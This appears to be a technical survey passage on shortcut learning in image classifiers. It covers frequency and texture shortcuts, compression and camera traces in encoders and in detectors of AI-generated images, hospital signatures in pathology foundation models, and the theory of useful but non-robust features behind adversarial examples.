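Yin and colleagues also added single-frequency waves, one at a time, to ImageNet pictures and plotted the error rate for each. A network with ordinary training was highly sensitive to nearly all of the waves except those with the very lowest frequencies, and some waves that left the objects fully recognisable reduced its accuracy to below 10%. These results show which disturbances cause errors, but not that the network had learned to associate any of the waves with a class.

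Models can also depend too much on low frequencies, although most research has focused on high ones. In *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning*, Şirin, Hou and colleagues (2026) studied tasks in which objects with distinct outlines hardly matter, such as classifying tissue samples, fabrics and types of ground. When they removed the lowest frequencies from both training and test images and retrained the networks from scratch, accuracy rose by as much as 10%, even though the images contained less information. The gain was only 0.6% on CIFAR-10, a dataset of object images.

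Şirin and colleagues' explanation is that low frequencies carry a few simple background cues, such as shading or camera effects, which a network learns quickly and then relies on more than the more informative fine pattern. Artificial fog, which mostly alters low frequencies, cut the accuracy of ordinary networks by as much as 70%, and removing the low frequencies recovered up to 40%. Şirin and colleagues also found similar shortcuts in some large pretrained models. These results are fairly encouraging for a word-based audit, since a cue such as "darker towards one side" is easy to describe in plain English.

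### Searching for frequency shortcuts

A low-pass or high-pass filter divides the spectrum very coarsely, but a network may recognize a class by a few scattered frequencies. In *What do neural networks learn in image classification?*, Wang, Veldhuis and colleagues (2023) used artificial images to show that these frequencies can be anywhere in the spectrum. They gave one class frequencies from a single band and the other classes a mixture. The networks learned the single-band class first whichever band it was, including the highest. In ten classes of real photographs, zebras had unusually strong middle and high frequencies, while hummingbirds had unusually weak frequencies across almost the whole spectrum. A network learned to pick out both classes early in training.

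To find the frequencies that matter for a class, they removed one frequency at a time from its images and recorded how much the model's loss increased (the loss is small when the model assigns high probability to the right label). They then kept the 5% of frequencies whose removal increased the loss most. If two frequencies carry the same information, removing only one doesn't increase the loss, so this method discards both, even if the model relies on that information.

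The newer search by Wang and colleagues, in the 2025 paper on ImageNet, tests frequencies in groups. It first divides the spectrum of a 224-by-224 image into large square patches, 56 frequencies on a side, with some overlapping so that a cue on a border is not split. It then draws a random 60% of the patches, removes all other frequencies from a sample of training images, and measures the model's loss on each class. After 500 draws, it keeps the few combinations with the lowest loss for each class and passes them to the next stage.

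The second stage works inside those survivors. It takes one of them, divides it into patches half the size, again draws 60%, and measures the loss again. There are six stages, ending with patches two frequencies wide. Because each stage keeps 60% of what the previous one kept, the share of the spectrum that remains at the end is

0.6⁶ ≈ 0.047

or about 5%. The best surviving combination for a class becomes its *dominant frequency map*. One measurement serves all the classes at once, so the search takes about nine days on a single graphics processor for the 1,000 classes of ImageNet. Wang and colleagues estimate that the older method would need 354.

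In the last step, they filter the test images of each class through that class's map and measure the share that the model still recognises, which is the true positive rate. If this rate exceeds a chosen threshold, they count the class as having a frequency shortcut.

On ImageNet-10, a selection of ten classes, ResNet-18 reached at least 0.6 for six: airliner, Siamese cat, ox, frog, zebra and container ship. The older method had found strong shortcuts only for the zebra and the Siamese cat. The model recognised 2% of oxen from the frequencies the older method chose and 90% from those the newer one chose.

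Results are very different for models that distinguish 1,000 classes. The table gives the number of classes that pass each threshold when about 5% of the spectrum remains. ResNet-18 and ResNet-50 are convolutional networks, ViT-B is a vision transformer, and CCT is a compact transformer that also uses convolution.

| Model | Above 0.1 | Above 0.3 | Above 0.5 | Above 0.6 | Above 0.7 | Above 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
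| ResNet-18 | 343 | 116 | 22 | 16 | 7 | 1 |
| ResNet-50 | 421 | 149 | 33 | 18 | 5 | 1 |
| ViT-B | 520 | 183 | 54 | 30 | 7 | 1 |
| CCT | 781 | 408 | 142 | 88 | 34 | 3 |

At the threshold of 0.6, ResNet-18 has strong shortcuts for six of the ten classes in the small dataset and for 16 of the 1,000 in the large one. A model with ten classes can rely on much cruder cues, and guessing alone makes it right 10% of the time. The large search may also have missed some strong shortcuts, because it was made less thorough to save time. Still, the small dataset's result is a poor guide to how common such shortcuts are in a full-sized classifier. The counts also depend on how much of the spectrum the search keeps. If it stops after three stages, with 22% left, 516 classes pass 0.6 for ResNet-18, but the images then look almost like the originals.

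Only one class, "window screen", passed 0.9 for ResNet-18, which recognised 94% of window screens from the filtered images and 66% from the full ones. Wang and colleagues conclude that in such cases the model relies mainly on the dominant frequencies and has not learned much else about the object. This is plausible because a full photograph of a window screen also shows a window, a view and perhaps other objects, each of which may suggest another label, and the filter removes most of them.

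The true positive rate alone also can't rule out that a model might call nearly any filtered image a window screen, since an image that keeps 5% of its frequencies tends to show repeating patterns whatever was in it originally. In the 2023 paper, Wang and colleagues also filtered the images of the other nine classes through each map. A ResNet-18 whose training included pictures with altered textures recognised 98% of the filtered Siamese cats, but it also applied that label to 55% of the filtered images from the other classes. With 50 test images per class, about 295 images received the label, and 49 of them, or one in six, were Siamese cats. An ordinary ResNet-18 labelled 93 filtered images as zebras, and 40 of them were zebras.

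They treat these false positives as a sign of a shortcut, since the model evidently connects the frequencies with the class. But if a filtered picture of a truck can supply the same cue, some of the cue comes from the filter. The 2025 counts are based on true positive rates, so some of the classes in the table may be there because of this effect.

Even when a class passes the test legitimately, the result shows only that the frequencies are enough for the model to recognise it. The model might do equally well from the other 95%. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this, using CCT as their example. CCT has by far the most shortcut classes of the four models, yet it scored 57.7% on the corrupted photographs of ImageNet-C, against 48.9% for ResNet-50, which is about equally accurate on clean images. CCT apparently learned much more than the easy frequencies.

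Whether the shortcuts do harm depends on the new images. On ImageNet-C and under adversarial perturbation, the models did better on shortcut classes than on the others. They did worse on the shortcut classes on ImageNet-R, which shows 200 of the classes in forms such as cartoons, paintings and toys. Wang and colleagues attribute the reversal to texture, which a corrupted photograph largely keeps and a cartoon does not. However, the comparison is between different classes, and those with a distinctive surface may be harder for any model to recognise in a cartoon. Their earlier paper gives a more direct example, in which a network labelled a person in zebra-print clothes "zebra" with high confidence and mistook a horse, which is shaped like a zebra, for an ox.

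In their supplement, Wang and colleagues report running the search five times on a network trained on CIFAR-10. For airplanes, the runs returned different frequencies, but the filtered pictures looked alike, with strip-like lines that differed mainly in direction. A list of frequencies would therefore be too specific a description of what the network uses, and "thin straight lines" might be more accurate.

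### Do networks classify by texture?

Most of the frequency shortcuts on ImageNet correspond to textures, which fits the familiar claim that ImageNet networks go by texture where people go by shape. The claim comes from an experiment that Robert Geirhos and colleagues published in 2019. They used a technique called style transfer to give the shape of one object the texture of another, for example an airplane with the texture of clocks, and asked people and networks what the picture showed. The measure was the shape bias,

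*n*_shape / (*n*_shape + *n*_texture)

where *n*_shape counts the answers that match the shape and *n*_texture those that match the texture. People mostly chose the shape, and convolutional networks mostly chose the texture.

*ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (Burgert, Stoll and colleagues, 2025) argues that these pictures are a poor test. The borrowed texture includes colours and bits of outline, and it covers the background as well as the object, so there is more of it to detect. The human participants answered by clicking on silhouette icons, which may have nudged them towards shape. More fundamentally, a forced choice shows which cue a model follows when two conflict, but the model may still rely heavily on the other cue in ordinary photographs.

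Burgert and colleagues therefore weakened one cue at a time in 800 ordinary photographs from 16 categories. They disrupted shape by cutting each picture into squares and shuffling them, using a 3-by-3 grid for the overall outline and a 6-by-6 grid for local parts. They suppressed texture with a filter that smooths fine detail but keeps edges, and removed colour by converting the picture to greyscale. Twenty people saw each picture for a fifth of a second. The table shows how much of their original accuracy people and three networks kept.

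| | Overall shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Texture smoothed | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97% | 76% | 98% | 100% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83% | 28% | 80% | 92% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94% | 62% | 87% | 95% |
| CLIP | 96% | 76% | 95% | 98% |

Shuffling 36 squares leaves the texture inside each square intact, so a network that classified by texture alone should have kept most of its accuracy. The tested network kept only 28% of it. Some of that loss may come from the artificial edges where the squares meet, but modern training reduced the loss considerably without changing the architecture, and CLIP did about as well as people.

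The evidence that texture matters little is weaker. Burgert and colleagues found that the smoothing filter left about half of the texture in place, whereas the 6-by-6 shuffle left less than a fifth of the shape. A 20% loss after removing only about half of the texture could mean a substantial reliance on texture. They admit that no filter isolates a cue perfectly. The boundary between shape and texture is also unclear, since a single leopard spot is a local shape but a hundred of them form a texture.

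Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) report in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* that many of the textures in the 2019 pictures are hard for anybody to recognise. On a scale where 1 means perfect agreement, people's answers agreed at 0.29 for texture and 0.73 for shape. The shape bias also doesn't show how well a network recognises either cue, since a network that gets 8% of the shapes and 2% of the textures right scores the same as one that gets 80% and 20%. Kim, Lee and colleagues fault Burgert and colleagues for not fully accounting for low-level texture cues.

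Their replacement uses 20 classes, half with a distinctive shape, such as an hourglass, and half with a distinctive texture, such as brain coral, and presents each cue separately. When choosing among all the ImageNet labels, convolutional networks recognised 63% of the textures and 46% of the shapes on average, so they can identify some objects from texture alone. Together with the shuffling result, this suggests that networks use whichever cue suits the class and the training, and that the idea of a general texture bias seems too simple.

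If local shape matters as much as Burgert and colleagues find, that helps word-based audits of everyday photographs, because the parts of objects usually have names and features like "pointed ears" are easy to report. But the pattern changes with the kind of image. When they trained ResNet-50 on medical images, shuffling reduced performance less, and removing colour caused a large drop on most of the colour datasets. On satellite and aerial images, smoothing the texture reduced performance much more than it did elsewhere, and removing colour also reduced it. English speakers describe colours fairly consistently, so a colour shortcut in tissue images might be easy to convey. Conveying a texture shortcut in satellite images would depend on the vocabulary for textures.

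### Which textures have names

In *Describing Textures in the Wild* (2013), Cimpoi and colleagues selected 47 words for textures, such as "striped", "meshed" and "scaly". These are the nearest thing to a standard vocabulary. The paper also introduced the Describable Textures Dataset, which has 120 pictures from the web for each word. Cimpoi and colleagues stress that the words record human judgements. The words describe how a surface looks, not what it is made of, and several can apply to one picture.

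Adding scores for a list of 47 texture words to other measurements helped programs recognise materials, although nobody had chosen the words for that purpose. Wu and colleagues trained models on a much larger set of free descriptions and used the models to explain in words which textures distinguish similar categories. On a collection of bird photographs, their descriptions worked better than attributes designed by experts. An auditor therefore has words for a feature such as a bird's speckled breast, and a way to match them to pictures.

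Words for textures are much less specific than the patterns they describe. *From BoW to CNN* (2018), a survey of texture recognition, shows visibly different textures and notes that all of them might be called "braided". The survey also describes an older scheme that rates textures on six scales, including coarseness, contrast and directionality. These ratings could distinguish one braided texture from another, but they are measurements, and a reader would need software or reference pictures to apply them.

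A texture word that is too broad to count as a finding can still be a useful lead. Suppose a network recognises window screens by a mesh with about 40 wires across the picture, and an auditor reports "fine mesh". An engineer who then tested the network on pictures of tennis rackets, sieves and fencing masks would soon discover that the spacing of the mesh matters.

### What a captioner could report

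A captioning model also has to perceive the pattern. *Contrast Sensitivity in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025) measures how faint a pattern can be before a model stops detecting it, a standard test of human eyesight, and reports large differences between models. Most were less sensitive than people to low frequencies, and some were more sensitive to high ones, where human sight declines. A captioner might therefore register detail that people miss, but it would have had little chance to learn words for that detail because the people who write captions can't see it.

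According to *Cross-Modal Attention Acts as a Frequency Filter* (2026), a prompt that specifies a task also changes which spatial scales a vision-language model uses. "Describe the image" may therefore steer a model towards the scale of objects, and an auditor looking for frequency shortcuts would do better to ask about surface, sharpness and lighting. Prompts can also be more technical, such as one in *Steering What VLMs Should See Beyond the Limits of Prompting* (2026) that asks which option "best describes the lowest frequencies of the image".

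On this evidence, a captioner could in principle report the zebra shortcut. The frequencies amount to black-and-white stripes, and a reader given that phrase would pick out the person in zebra-print clothes, which is where the network goes wrong. "Thin straight lines" would be an adequate description for the airplanes. Because the search did not find a single direction, a more precise phrase might be no more accurate. The shading that Şirin and colleagues blame in fabric and tissue images can also be described. The weak frequencies of the hummingbirds probably can be too, if they come from the smooth, blurred backgrounds common in close-up photographs of small birds. If any of these features go unreported, the likely reason is that nobody asks about them.

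The captioner can only partly describe a mesh or weave with a particular spacing, because it can name the type of pattern but not the exact spacing that matters.

A captioner that has learned from human descriptions and sees the ordinary photograph cannot describe the faint detail in the experiments of Yin and colleagues. Jo and Bengio's randomly filtered pictures are even harder to describe. They all lack the same tenth of their frequencies, which affected the networks trained on them, but the loss does not show up as stripes, blur or any other recognisable pattern. The only exact description is a list of the missing frequencies, which has about 300 entries for a colour picture of 32 by 32 pixels.

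## Compression, resizing and camera traces

JPEG compression discards some of the frequencies in an image, and most photographs on the web have gone through it at least once. It leaves an *acquisition or processing trace*, a mark that a camera, a scanner, compression or resizing puts into an image regardless of what the image shows.

### How the marks get into an image

When a program saves a photograph as a JPEG, it separates brightness from colour and often stores the colour at half the resolution, because people see colour detail poorly. It then cuts the picture into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels and calculates how much of each of 64 wave patterns a block contains. Most of the loss comes next, when the program divides the strength of each wave by a number *q* from a table and rounds the result:

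restored strength = *q* × round(original strength / *q*)

Suppose *q* is 10. A strength of 37 gives 3.7, which rounds to 4, so the wave is restored with a strength of 40. A strength of 4 gives 0.4, which rounds to 0, so the wave disappears from the block. After compression, all the strengths at that frequency lie at or very near multiples of 10, which no natural scene would produce.

Lower quality settings put larger numbers in the table, especially for high frequencies, so fine detail is lost first. *Spectral Tail Auxiliary Learning for AI-Generated Image Detection* (2026) tested qualities from 90 down to 60 and found less high-frequency energy at lower settings. At very low settings, neighbouring blocks no longer match at their edges, and *FAIR* (2026) reports severe 8-by-8 blocking. At quality 95, most people see nothing wrong, but the regular spacing is still there.

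Resizing leaves a different kind of regularity. If a program doubles the width of a picture by bilinear interpolation, a row of pixels with brightness 10, 20, 40 becomes 10, 15, 20, 30, 40. Every second pixel is exactly the average of its neighbours, a pattern that rarely continues for long in an untouched photograph. Shrinking a picture also leaves marks, whose strength depends on the original size. Most networks need input of one fixed size, so pictures from different sources need different amounts of resizing. Saleknia and Sabokrou (2026), in *What Are We Really Measuring?*, argue that these marks help models distinguish web collections of photographs.

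The camera leaves marks on a picture before it is compressed or resized. Some points on a sensor respond to light slightly more strongly than others, so the same faint pattern appears in every picture the sensor takes. Random noise increases when the photographer raises the sensitivity. Lenses darken the corners and bend straight lines slightly. Most sensors measure only one colour at each point, so the camera interpolates the other two, then removes noise, sharpens the picture and compresses it.

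A common way to sharpen a picture *x* is to exaggerate its difference from a blurred copy:

sharp(*x*) = α*x* + (1 − α) blur(*x*)

With α = 2, a pixel of brightness 100 whose blurred value is 90 becomes 110. Along an edge, the lighter side gets lighter and the darker side darker, which leaves a thin halo.

These marks are unrelated to whether a picture shows a cat or a tumour, but they predict the label when the classes come from different sources, as the cats and dogs from two websites did. Such a trace also covers the whole picture, and networks tend to rely more on cues that take up more of the image, so it may be easy to learn.

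### What image encoders retain

Ramos and colleagues found that many of these faint traces survive when an encoder condenses a picture into a few hundred numbers. Of their 47 encoders, 24 were contrastive image-text encoders such as CLIP, 11 were networks trained on ImageNet labels, and 12 were self-supervised networks, which learn from pictures without labels or captions.

They left each encoder unchanged and trained a linear probe on its output. A linear probe is a classifier that only computes weighted sums of the encoder's numbers, so it can succeed only if the output already contains the information in an easily readable form. To test compression, they saved pictures at quality 75, 85 or 95, with the colour at full or reduced resolution, and trained the probe to identify which of the six combinations had been used. For sharpening they used α values of 1, 2 and 4, and for resizing they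 halved the picture's dimensions, doubled them or left them alone.

Guessing would be right 17% of the time for compression and 33% for the other two. The best image-text encoders exceeded 80% accuracy on all three with ImageNet pictures, and the self-supervised networks generally did worst. Most ImageNet pictures were already JPEGs, so the probes were detecting a second round of compression.

Camera traces are harder to test, because the content of a photograph can give the camera away. Birds, for instance, tend to call for long lenses. Ramos and colleagues collected 356,459 photographs from Flickr with their camera data and covered the middle 95% of each one, which left a border too narrow for the encoders to recognise objects. They also made sure that no photographer appeared in both the training and the test pictures. (The conference version of the paper masked 90%. The revised version,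 which gives these results, crops all pictures to the same size before masking them, and its 95% is equivalent to the earlier 90%.)

Random guessing among the nine manufacturers would be right 11% of the time. The probe exceeded 20% accuracy on every image-text encoder and 30% on some, but it didn't exceed 30% on any self-supervised network. These accuracies are far too low to identify the maker of a single camera reliably, but a model can still benefit from learning an unreliable shortcut.

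A successful probe shows that an encoder retains a trace, but not that the trace interferes with recognising objects. To test for interference, Ramos and colleagues used the method described earlier for interpolation, which labels a test picture according to its nearest neighbours, the training pictures most similar to it. They compared five set-ups that differed in whether the training pictures were processed in the same way as the test picture.

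| Set-up | Training pictures of the correct class | Training pictures of other classes |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Same processing | Same processing |
| All different | Different | Different |
| Correct class matches | Same | Different |
| Other classes match | Different | Same |
| Random | Random | Random |

In the third and fourth set-ups, sharpening and resizing also changed the accuracy of some encoders, though less than compression did. Image-text encoders were the most affected. In the second set-up, accuracy was usually only slightly below the baseline, probably because every training picture differed from the test picture in the same way, so all the distances grew together and the ranking of the neighbours hardly changed.

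Standard robustness tests resemble this second set-up because they apply the same damage to all the test pictures. An encoder can do well on these tests and still make errors when compression is correlated with class.

The third and fourth set-ups are extreme, as Ramos and colleagues acknowledge, because they require a separate training set for every test picture. The nearest-neighbour method also can't adjust how much it relies on compression, whereas a trained classifier could learn to ignore compression where it doesn't help, or to rely on it even more where it does.

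In another experiment, they photographed 730 objects and scenes twice, once with a smartphone and once with an older digital camera, from the same angle and with comparable settings. Given one photo as a query, an encoder had to find the other photo of the same subject among photos of different subjects. Every encoder did worse when the photos of different subjects came from the same type of camera as the query than when they came from the other type. An encoder that found the match almost every time in the easier condition could fall below 85% in the harder one, because it ranked a photo of a different subject from the same type of camera above the matching photo from the other type.

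Some of that difference may be describable. Pictures from a 2008 compact camera and a recent phone can differ visibly in colour and contrast, and the description "looks like it was taken with an old digital camera" might help a reader sort them. The difference between quality 85 and quality 95 would be much harder to describe.

CLIP's vectors can therefore carry a compression cue into a word-based audit, as the cat-and-dog example assumed. Captions probably seldom mention such traces, though Ramos and colleagues didn't study this.

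Ramos and colleagues suspect that image-text encoders retain so much information about how software has processed a picture because of their training. Self-supervised training usually changes a picture's colours, blurs it and crops it, then trains the network to give the altered copies similar vectors. This makes the network less likely to record traces of processing. Image-text training normally uses much milder changes.

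To test this, they trained a CLIP-style encoder on captioned photographs with and without random colour changes, greyscale conversion and blurring. Training with these alterations greatly reduced both the probe's accuracy at identifying processing and the effect of processing on recognition. The reduction was smaller and less consistent for camera settings. But SigLIP, an image-text encoder trained without heavy alterations, also retains less information about JPEG than other image-text encoders, so something else must matter too. If the explanation is broadly right, training with heavy alterations makes an encoder safer to build a classifier on but less useful to an auditor looking for these traces.

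### Detectors of AI-generated images

The clearest examples of compression shortcuts come from detectors that try to tell photographs from AI-generated images. Compression traces are of little use for detecting cows, but a good generated image may look entirely real, so its detector has to use faint marks in the pixels. Ricker, Fischer and Quiring (2026) point out in *BIAS-ID* that this also makes such detectors sensitive to the marks left by ordinary processing.

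In *Fake or JPEG?*, Grommelt, Weiss and colleagues (2024) examined GenImage, a large collection used to train and test detectors. Its real photographs come from ImageNet and are JPEGs, mostly at quality 96, while its generated images are lossless PNGs. They found much the same imbalance in five other collections.

Grommelt and colleagues trained ResNet-50 detectors on GenImage and then compressed the generated test images. The detectors misclassified many of the compressed images as real, even at quality 95. Compression might have erased the generator's marks, so the researchers also tested uncompressed photographs of real faces, which have no such marks. A detector trained on Midjourney images correctly classified 80.45% of these photographs as real. Compressing the photographs raised that to 94.84% at quality 95, 98.93% at quality 90 and 100% at quality 60.

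Grommelt and colleagues also retrained the detectors with both classes compressed at quality 96. When they compressed the test images at quality 95, the new detectors averaged 67.17% across the generators, against 53.91% for the old ones. This is what one would expect if the old detectors had relied on the difference in compression, rather than if compression helped by removing fine detail in photographs that happened to resemble a generator's marks.

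Image size was a second shortcut. Each generator produces images of one fixed size, such as 256 by 256 pixels, while the photographs vary, and the detectors resize every image to 224 by 224. Grommelt and colleagues found that most of their detectors did worse on real photographs close in size to the generated images used in training. This effect was visible only in detectors trained on real and generated images with equal compression, because the original detectors relied on the compression cue and classified nearly all the photographs as real, whatever their size.

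They then matched both compression and size in the training data. Average accuracy across generators rose from 71.68% to 82.74% for ResNet-50 and from 74.09% to 85.83% for Swin-T, a transformer, although less than a quarter of the training images remained. Part of the gain may come from compressing the PNG test images to suit the new detectors. Detectors trained on Stable Diffusion images lost about 7 percentage points on images from Wukong, another generator with the same output size, which suggests that the earlier detectors had relied partly on size.

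A drop in accuracy on compressed images doesn't by itself show that a detector uses compression as a cue. To test for this, Ricker and colleagues subtract the detector's score for the original image from its score for the compressed one, where 0 means "real" and 1 means "generated". If compression only makes the task harder, scores should rise for real images and fall for generated ones by similar amounts, so the two average shifts should roughly cancel. If the detector treats compression as evidence for one class, the shifts won't cancel.

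Their overall measure adds the two average shifts at each quality level, takes the absolute value of the sum, and averages the results across levels, so it can range from 0 to 2. They trained three small detectors to check that the measure works.

| Compression in training | Average shift, real images | Average shift, generated images | Overall measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random for both classes | 0.077 | −0.030 | 0.053 |
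| Real images only | −0.489 | −0.571 | 1.059 |
| Generated images only | 0.624 | 0.252 | 0.876 |

The second and third detectors learned opposite rules. A standard robustness test, which compresses real and generated images equally, gave very similar results for both.

Ricker and colleagues tested six published detectors for sensitivity to compression, resizing, rotation and greyscale conversion, and found bias in all of them. As JPEG compression got stronger, two detectors that use frequency information, AIDE and SPAI, classified more images as real. On one pair of datasets, AIDE's average accuracy rose under compression even as its scores shifted towards "real", so accuracy alone would have suggested that compression helped.

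*How Fragile Are Training-Free AI-Generated Image Detectors?* (2026) shows how easily such a cue can affect an evaluation. Compression seemed to improve one detector that had never been trained to separate real from generated images. But the gain halved, from 0.022 to 0.011 on a scale with a maximum of 1, when the researchers saved all the images at the same quality. Almost all of the remaining gain came from a single generator.

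*Fusion Under Component Failure* (2026) describes a collection in which all the real images share one JPEG table and all the generated ones share another. A program could separate the classes perfectly from the file headers "without reading a single pixel". This shows that detectors could have used the compression cue, not that they did. The detectors in that study did much worse on a second collection, made of screenshots that had all gone through the same rescaling and compression. The test doesn't establish whether they did worse because they lost a compression cue or because they failed on a new kind of image.

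Some researchers now remove the difference before they start. For *AI-Generated Image Detectors Exploit Global Artifacts* (2026), the researchers saved every image with the same software and JPEG tables. *A Bias-Free Training Paradigm for More General AI-generated Image Detection* (2024) introduced B-Free, a detector trained on generated images that closely match real ones. Ricker and colleagues found that mild and moderate JPEG compression hardly affected B-Free on their main test images, but that rotation and shrinking did affect it. In late 2026, *Must You See Fakes to Catch Fakes?* reported that the performance of most trained detectors still varied widely when real and generated images came in different formats.

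### Hospital signatures in tissue slides

In pathology, the trace starts to form before imaging. A laboratory preserves a piece of tissue, slices it thinly and stains it with hematoxylin (bluish purple) and eosin (pink). A scanner then photographs the slide. According to *Evaluating JPEG2000 compression effects on prediction accuracy and storage efficiency*, software usually stores the image in small tiles, using JPEG or the related JPEG2000. Hospitals differ at every step, so each hospital's slides carry a recognisable signature.

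Howard, Dolezal and colleagues (2021), in *The impact of site-specific digital histology signatures on deep learning model accuracy*, trained networks to recognise which hospital a slide came from, using The Cancer Genome Atlas (TCGA), a public collection to which many hospitals contributed. They scored the networks by AUROC, the chance that a network ranks a random slide from a given hospital above a random slide from elsewhere, so guessing scores 0.5. The networks averaged between 0.964 and 0.998, depending on the type of cancer. A network that used patients' clinical details instead of slides averaged 0.623, so differences between the patients probably explain little of the result.

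Correcting the colours helped only modestly. With every method tested, including conversion to greyscale, the average stayed above 0.85 for every cancer. Texture statistics also still differed between hospitals more than colour statistics did. A pathologist could easily describe one hospital's slides as pinker than another's, but that description would miss whatever the networks still detect in greyscale.

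To find out whether models rely on the signature, Howard and colleagues compared two ways of dividing the slides. The ordinary way puts slides from the same hospital in both the training and the test data, while the other keeps each hospital's slides together in one set. Of 56 characteristics that networks could predict with the ordinary division, 51 became harder to predict when each hospital's slides were kept together, and 20 were no longer predictable. For breast cancer, the AUROC for predicting a patient's genetic ancestry fell from 0.798 to 0.507.

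Results changed little for features that pathologists can see under a microscope, such as tumour grade. The networks seem to have relied on the hospital's signature mostly where the tissue itself was less informative. Keeping hospitals apart can also hide a real biological link that exists at only one of them, so the signature may not explain the whole decline.

Pathologists now have foundation models, which are large encoders trained on huge numbers of slides and meant to serve many tasks. de Jong, Marcus and Teuwen (2025), in *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences*, tested ten of them on 2,000 small patches of tissue from five cancers and five centres. For each patch, they found the 50 patches with the most similar vectors and calculated

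robustness index = neighbours with the same cancer / neighbours from the same centre

with both counts summed over all the patches. Only one model, Virchow2, scored above 1, at 1.2. Phikon-v2 scored 0.74, and a simple classifier could name the centre from its vectors 99.3% of the time but the type of cancer only 83% of the time.

They also looked at the neighbours responsible for wrong diagnoses. If the centre made no difference, a fifth of these neighbours should have come from the same centre as the misclassified patch. For Phikon-v2, over 95% of the closest ones did. This is better evidence of reliance than the probe, because it connects the signature to particular errors.

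*Towards Robust Foundation Models for Digital Pathology* (Kömen, de Jong and colleagues, 2025) extended the work to 20 models and 34 medical centres and found the weakness in every model. According to BIFOLD, a Berlin research institute involved in the study, the source hospital could be predicted from the models' vectors with 88 to 98% accuracy. In one case, a model labelled a clearly malignant patch as normal because it came from a hospital the model associated with healthy tissue.

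Controlled experiments are somewhat more reassuring. *Impact of tissue staining and scanner variation* tested seven models on soft tissue tumours with varied stains and scanners. Several foundation models still performed well, particularly when the training data included a few slides with different staining. But *Distilling Pathology Foundation Models for Mitotic Figure Classification* (2026) recounts tests on rescanned slides in which the predicted probabilities shifted even though AUROC, which measures how well a model ranks patients, hardly changed. A hospital that acts on every probability above 0.5 would then miss more cases, or raise more false alarms, after buying a new scanner.

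Fine-tuning can remove much of the stain and scanner signature. *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026) trained seven foundation models on a public set of tissue samples prepared with 13 staining protocols and scanned on seven machines. The models had to match a patch with the same spot of tissue under a different stain or scanner. All the wrong answers shared the stain and scanner of the right one, so the signature couldn't help a model choose.

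The models' scores on a newer version of the robustness index, which has a maximum of 1, rose from a range of 0.470 to 0.861 to a range of 0.836 to 0.909. The researchers used that index to decide when to stop training, which may have inflated the scores slightly. But the models also got better at matching tissue across stains and scanners held back from training and, on average, at predicting gene activity and classifying cancers. This fits Ramos and colleagues' explanation for ordinary photographs, since both remedies train an encoder to ignore differences that don't matter.

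### When the file names the trace

Most of the traces in these studies were easy to name because there were records of them. Grommelt and colleagues could compare file formats and quality settings, and Ramos and colleagues could read the camera's model and settings from the Exif data that cameras write into image files. An auditor could use such records the way Ghosh and colleagues used the file data of mammograms.

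Such records are often missing or wrong. Most image datasets don't include Exif data. In one collection that Grommelt and colleagues surveyed, most of the PNG photographs were originally JPEGs. Ricker and colleagues had to exclude a set of images generated by Adobe's Firefly because the supposed PNGs turned out to be JPEGs.

TCGA's codes identify the hospital that supplied a slide. That is enough to keep hospitals apart in a test, but not to show whether a network recognises the hospital by its stain, its scanner or its compression. Howard and colleagues thought staining was the main cause, partly because the slides their network separated ranged from purple to pink. But they noted that stain and JPEG quality might be confounded, and they hadn't tested whether their networks could detect compression. To separate the two, someone would have to rescan the same slides or save the same scans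 at different JPEG qualities.

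## Non-robust features and the experiments that isolate them

Researchers isolate non-robust features with adversarial perturbations, which are small, calculated changes to an image that can make a network label a panda a gibbon. They use this method because nobody has a list of non-robust features to vary on purpose, the way researchers can vary a known cue such as the scanner or JPEG setting.

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar et al., 2019) argued that perturbations often cause these errors by changing features that predict the label on ordinary images. Many researchers had regarded the errors as accidents, caused by overfitting or by the huge number of possible images. The online journal *Distill* published several comments on the paper, some with new experiments, and researchers still disagree about how to interpret the results.

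### Useful features and robust features

Ilyas and colleagues start with two classes, labelled +1 and −1. A feature is a function *f* that assigns a number to an image *x*, such as how furry the image looks. They scale every feature to have an average of 0 and a variance of 1 over the data. Its usefulness is

E[*y* · *f*(*x*)]

where *y* is the label and E is the average over all images. Usefulness is high when the feature tends to be positive for one class and negative for the other. If the classes are equally common, it equals the correlation between feature and label.

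Robust usefulness is the same average after an attacker has made the worst allowed change δ to each image:

E[minimum over δ of *y* · *f*(*x* + δ)]

The allowed changes are usually all those up to some size ε. A feature is useful but non-robust if its usefulness is clearly positive and its robust usefulness is negative. Such a feature helps classify ordinary images, but an attacker can alter an image so that the feature points to the wrong class.

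Ordinary training rewards a network for using any useful feature, whether or not it is robust. *Adversarial training* computes a damaging perturbation of each training image and trains the network on the perturbed image, which discourages it from using non-robust features. Below, a "robust network" means one trained this way.

Goh (2019), in *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features*, worked out the case of linear features, which are weighted sums of the pixel values. If *a* is the list of weights and *s* is the standard deviation of the weighted sum over the data, then

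robust usefulness = usefulness − ε × ‖*a*‖ / *s*

Here ‖*a*‖ is the length of *a*, the square root of the sum of its squared entries, and ε is the length of the perturbation. The attacker's best perturbation is proportional to *a* and shifts the feature by the same amount in every image.

For example, suppose ε = 0.5 and two features have weights of length 1. The first measures overall brightness, which varies a lot between photographs, so *s* is 5. The second measures a faint, fine pattern, and *s* is 0.5. Both have a usefulness of 0.3, so they predict the label equally well. The penalty for brightness is 0.5/5 = 0.1, which leaves a robust usefulness of 0.2. The penalty for the fine pattern is 0.5/0.5 = 1, which leaves −0.7. A linear feature is therefore fragile if the data vary little along it, as photographs do in their fine detail.

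Goh found that the high-frequency patterns in CIFAR-10 pictures of trucks and frogs were fragile but also less useful, and no single pattern stood out as both useful and non-robust. A combination of patterns can still be both. Suppose 100 uncorrelated fine patterns each have a usefulness of only 0.05. Added together and rescaled, they form a feature with a usefulness of 100 × 0.05/√100 = 0.5. If *s* is 0.5 for each pattern and the patterns don't overlap, the penalty is still 1, so the robust usefulness is −0.5. Somebody who inspected the patterns one at a time would probably dismiss them all.

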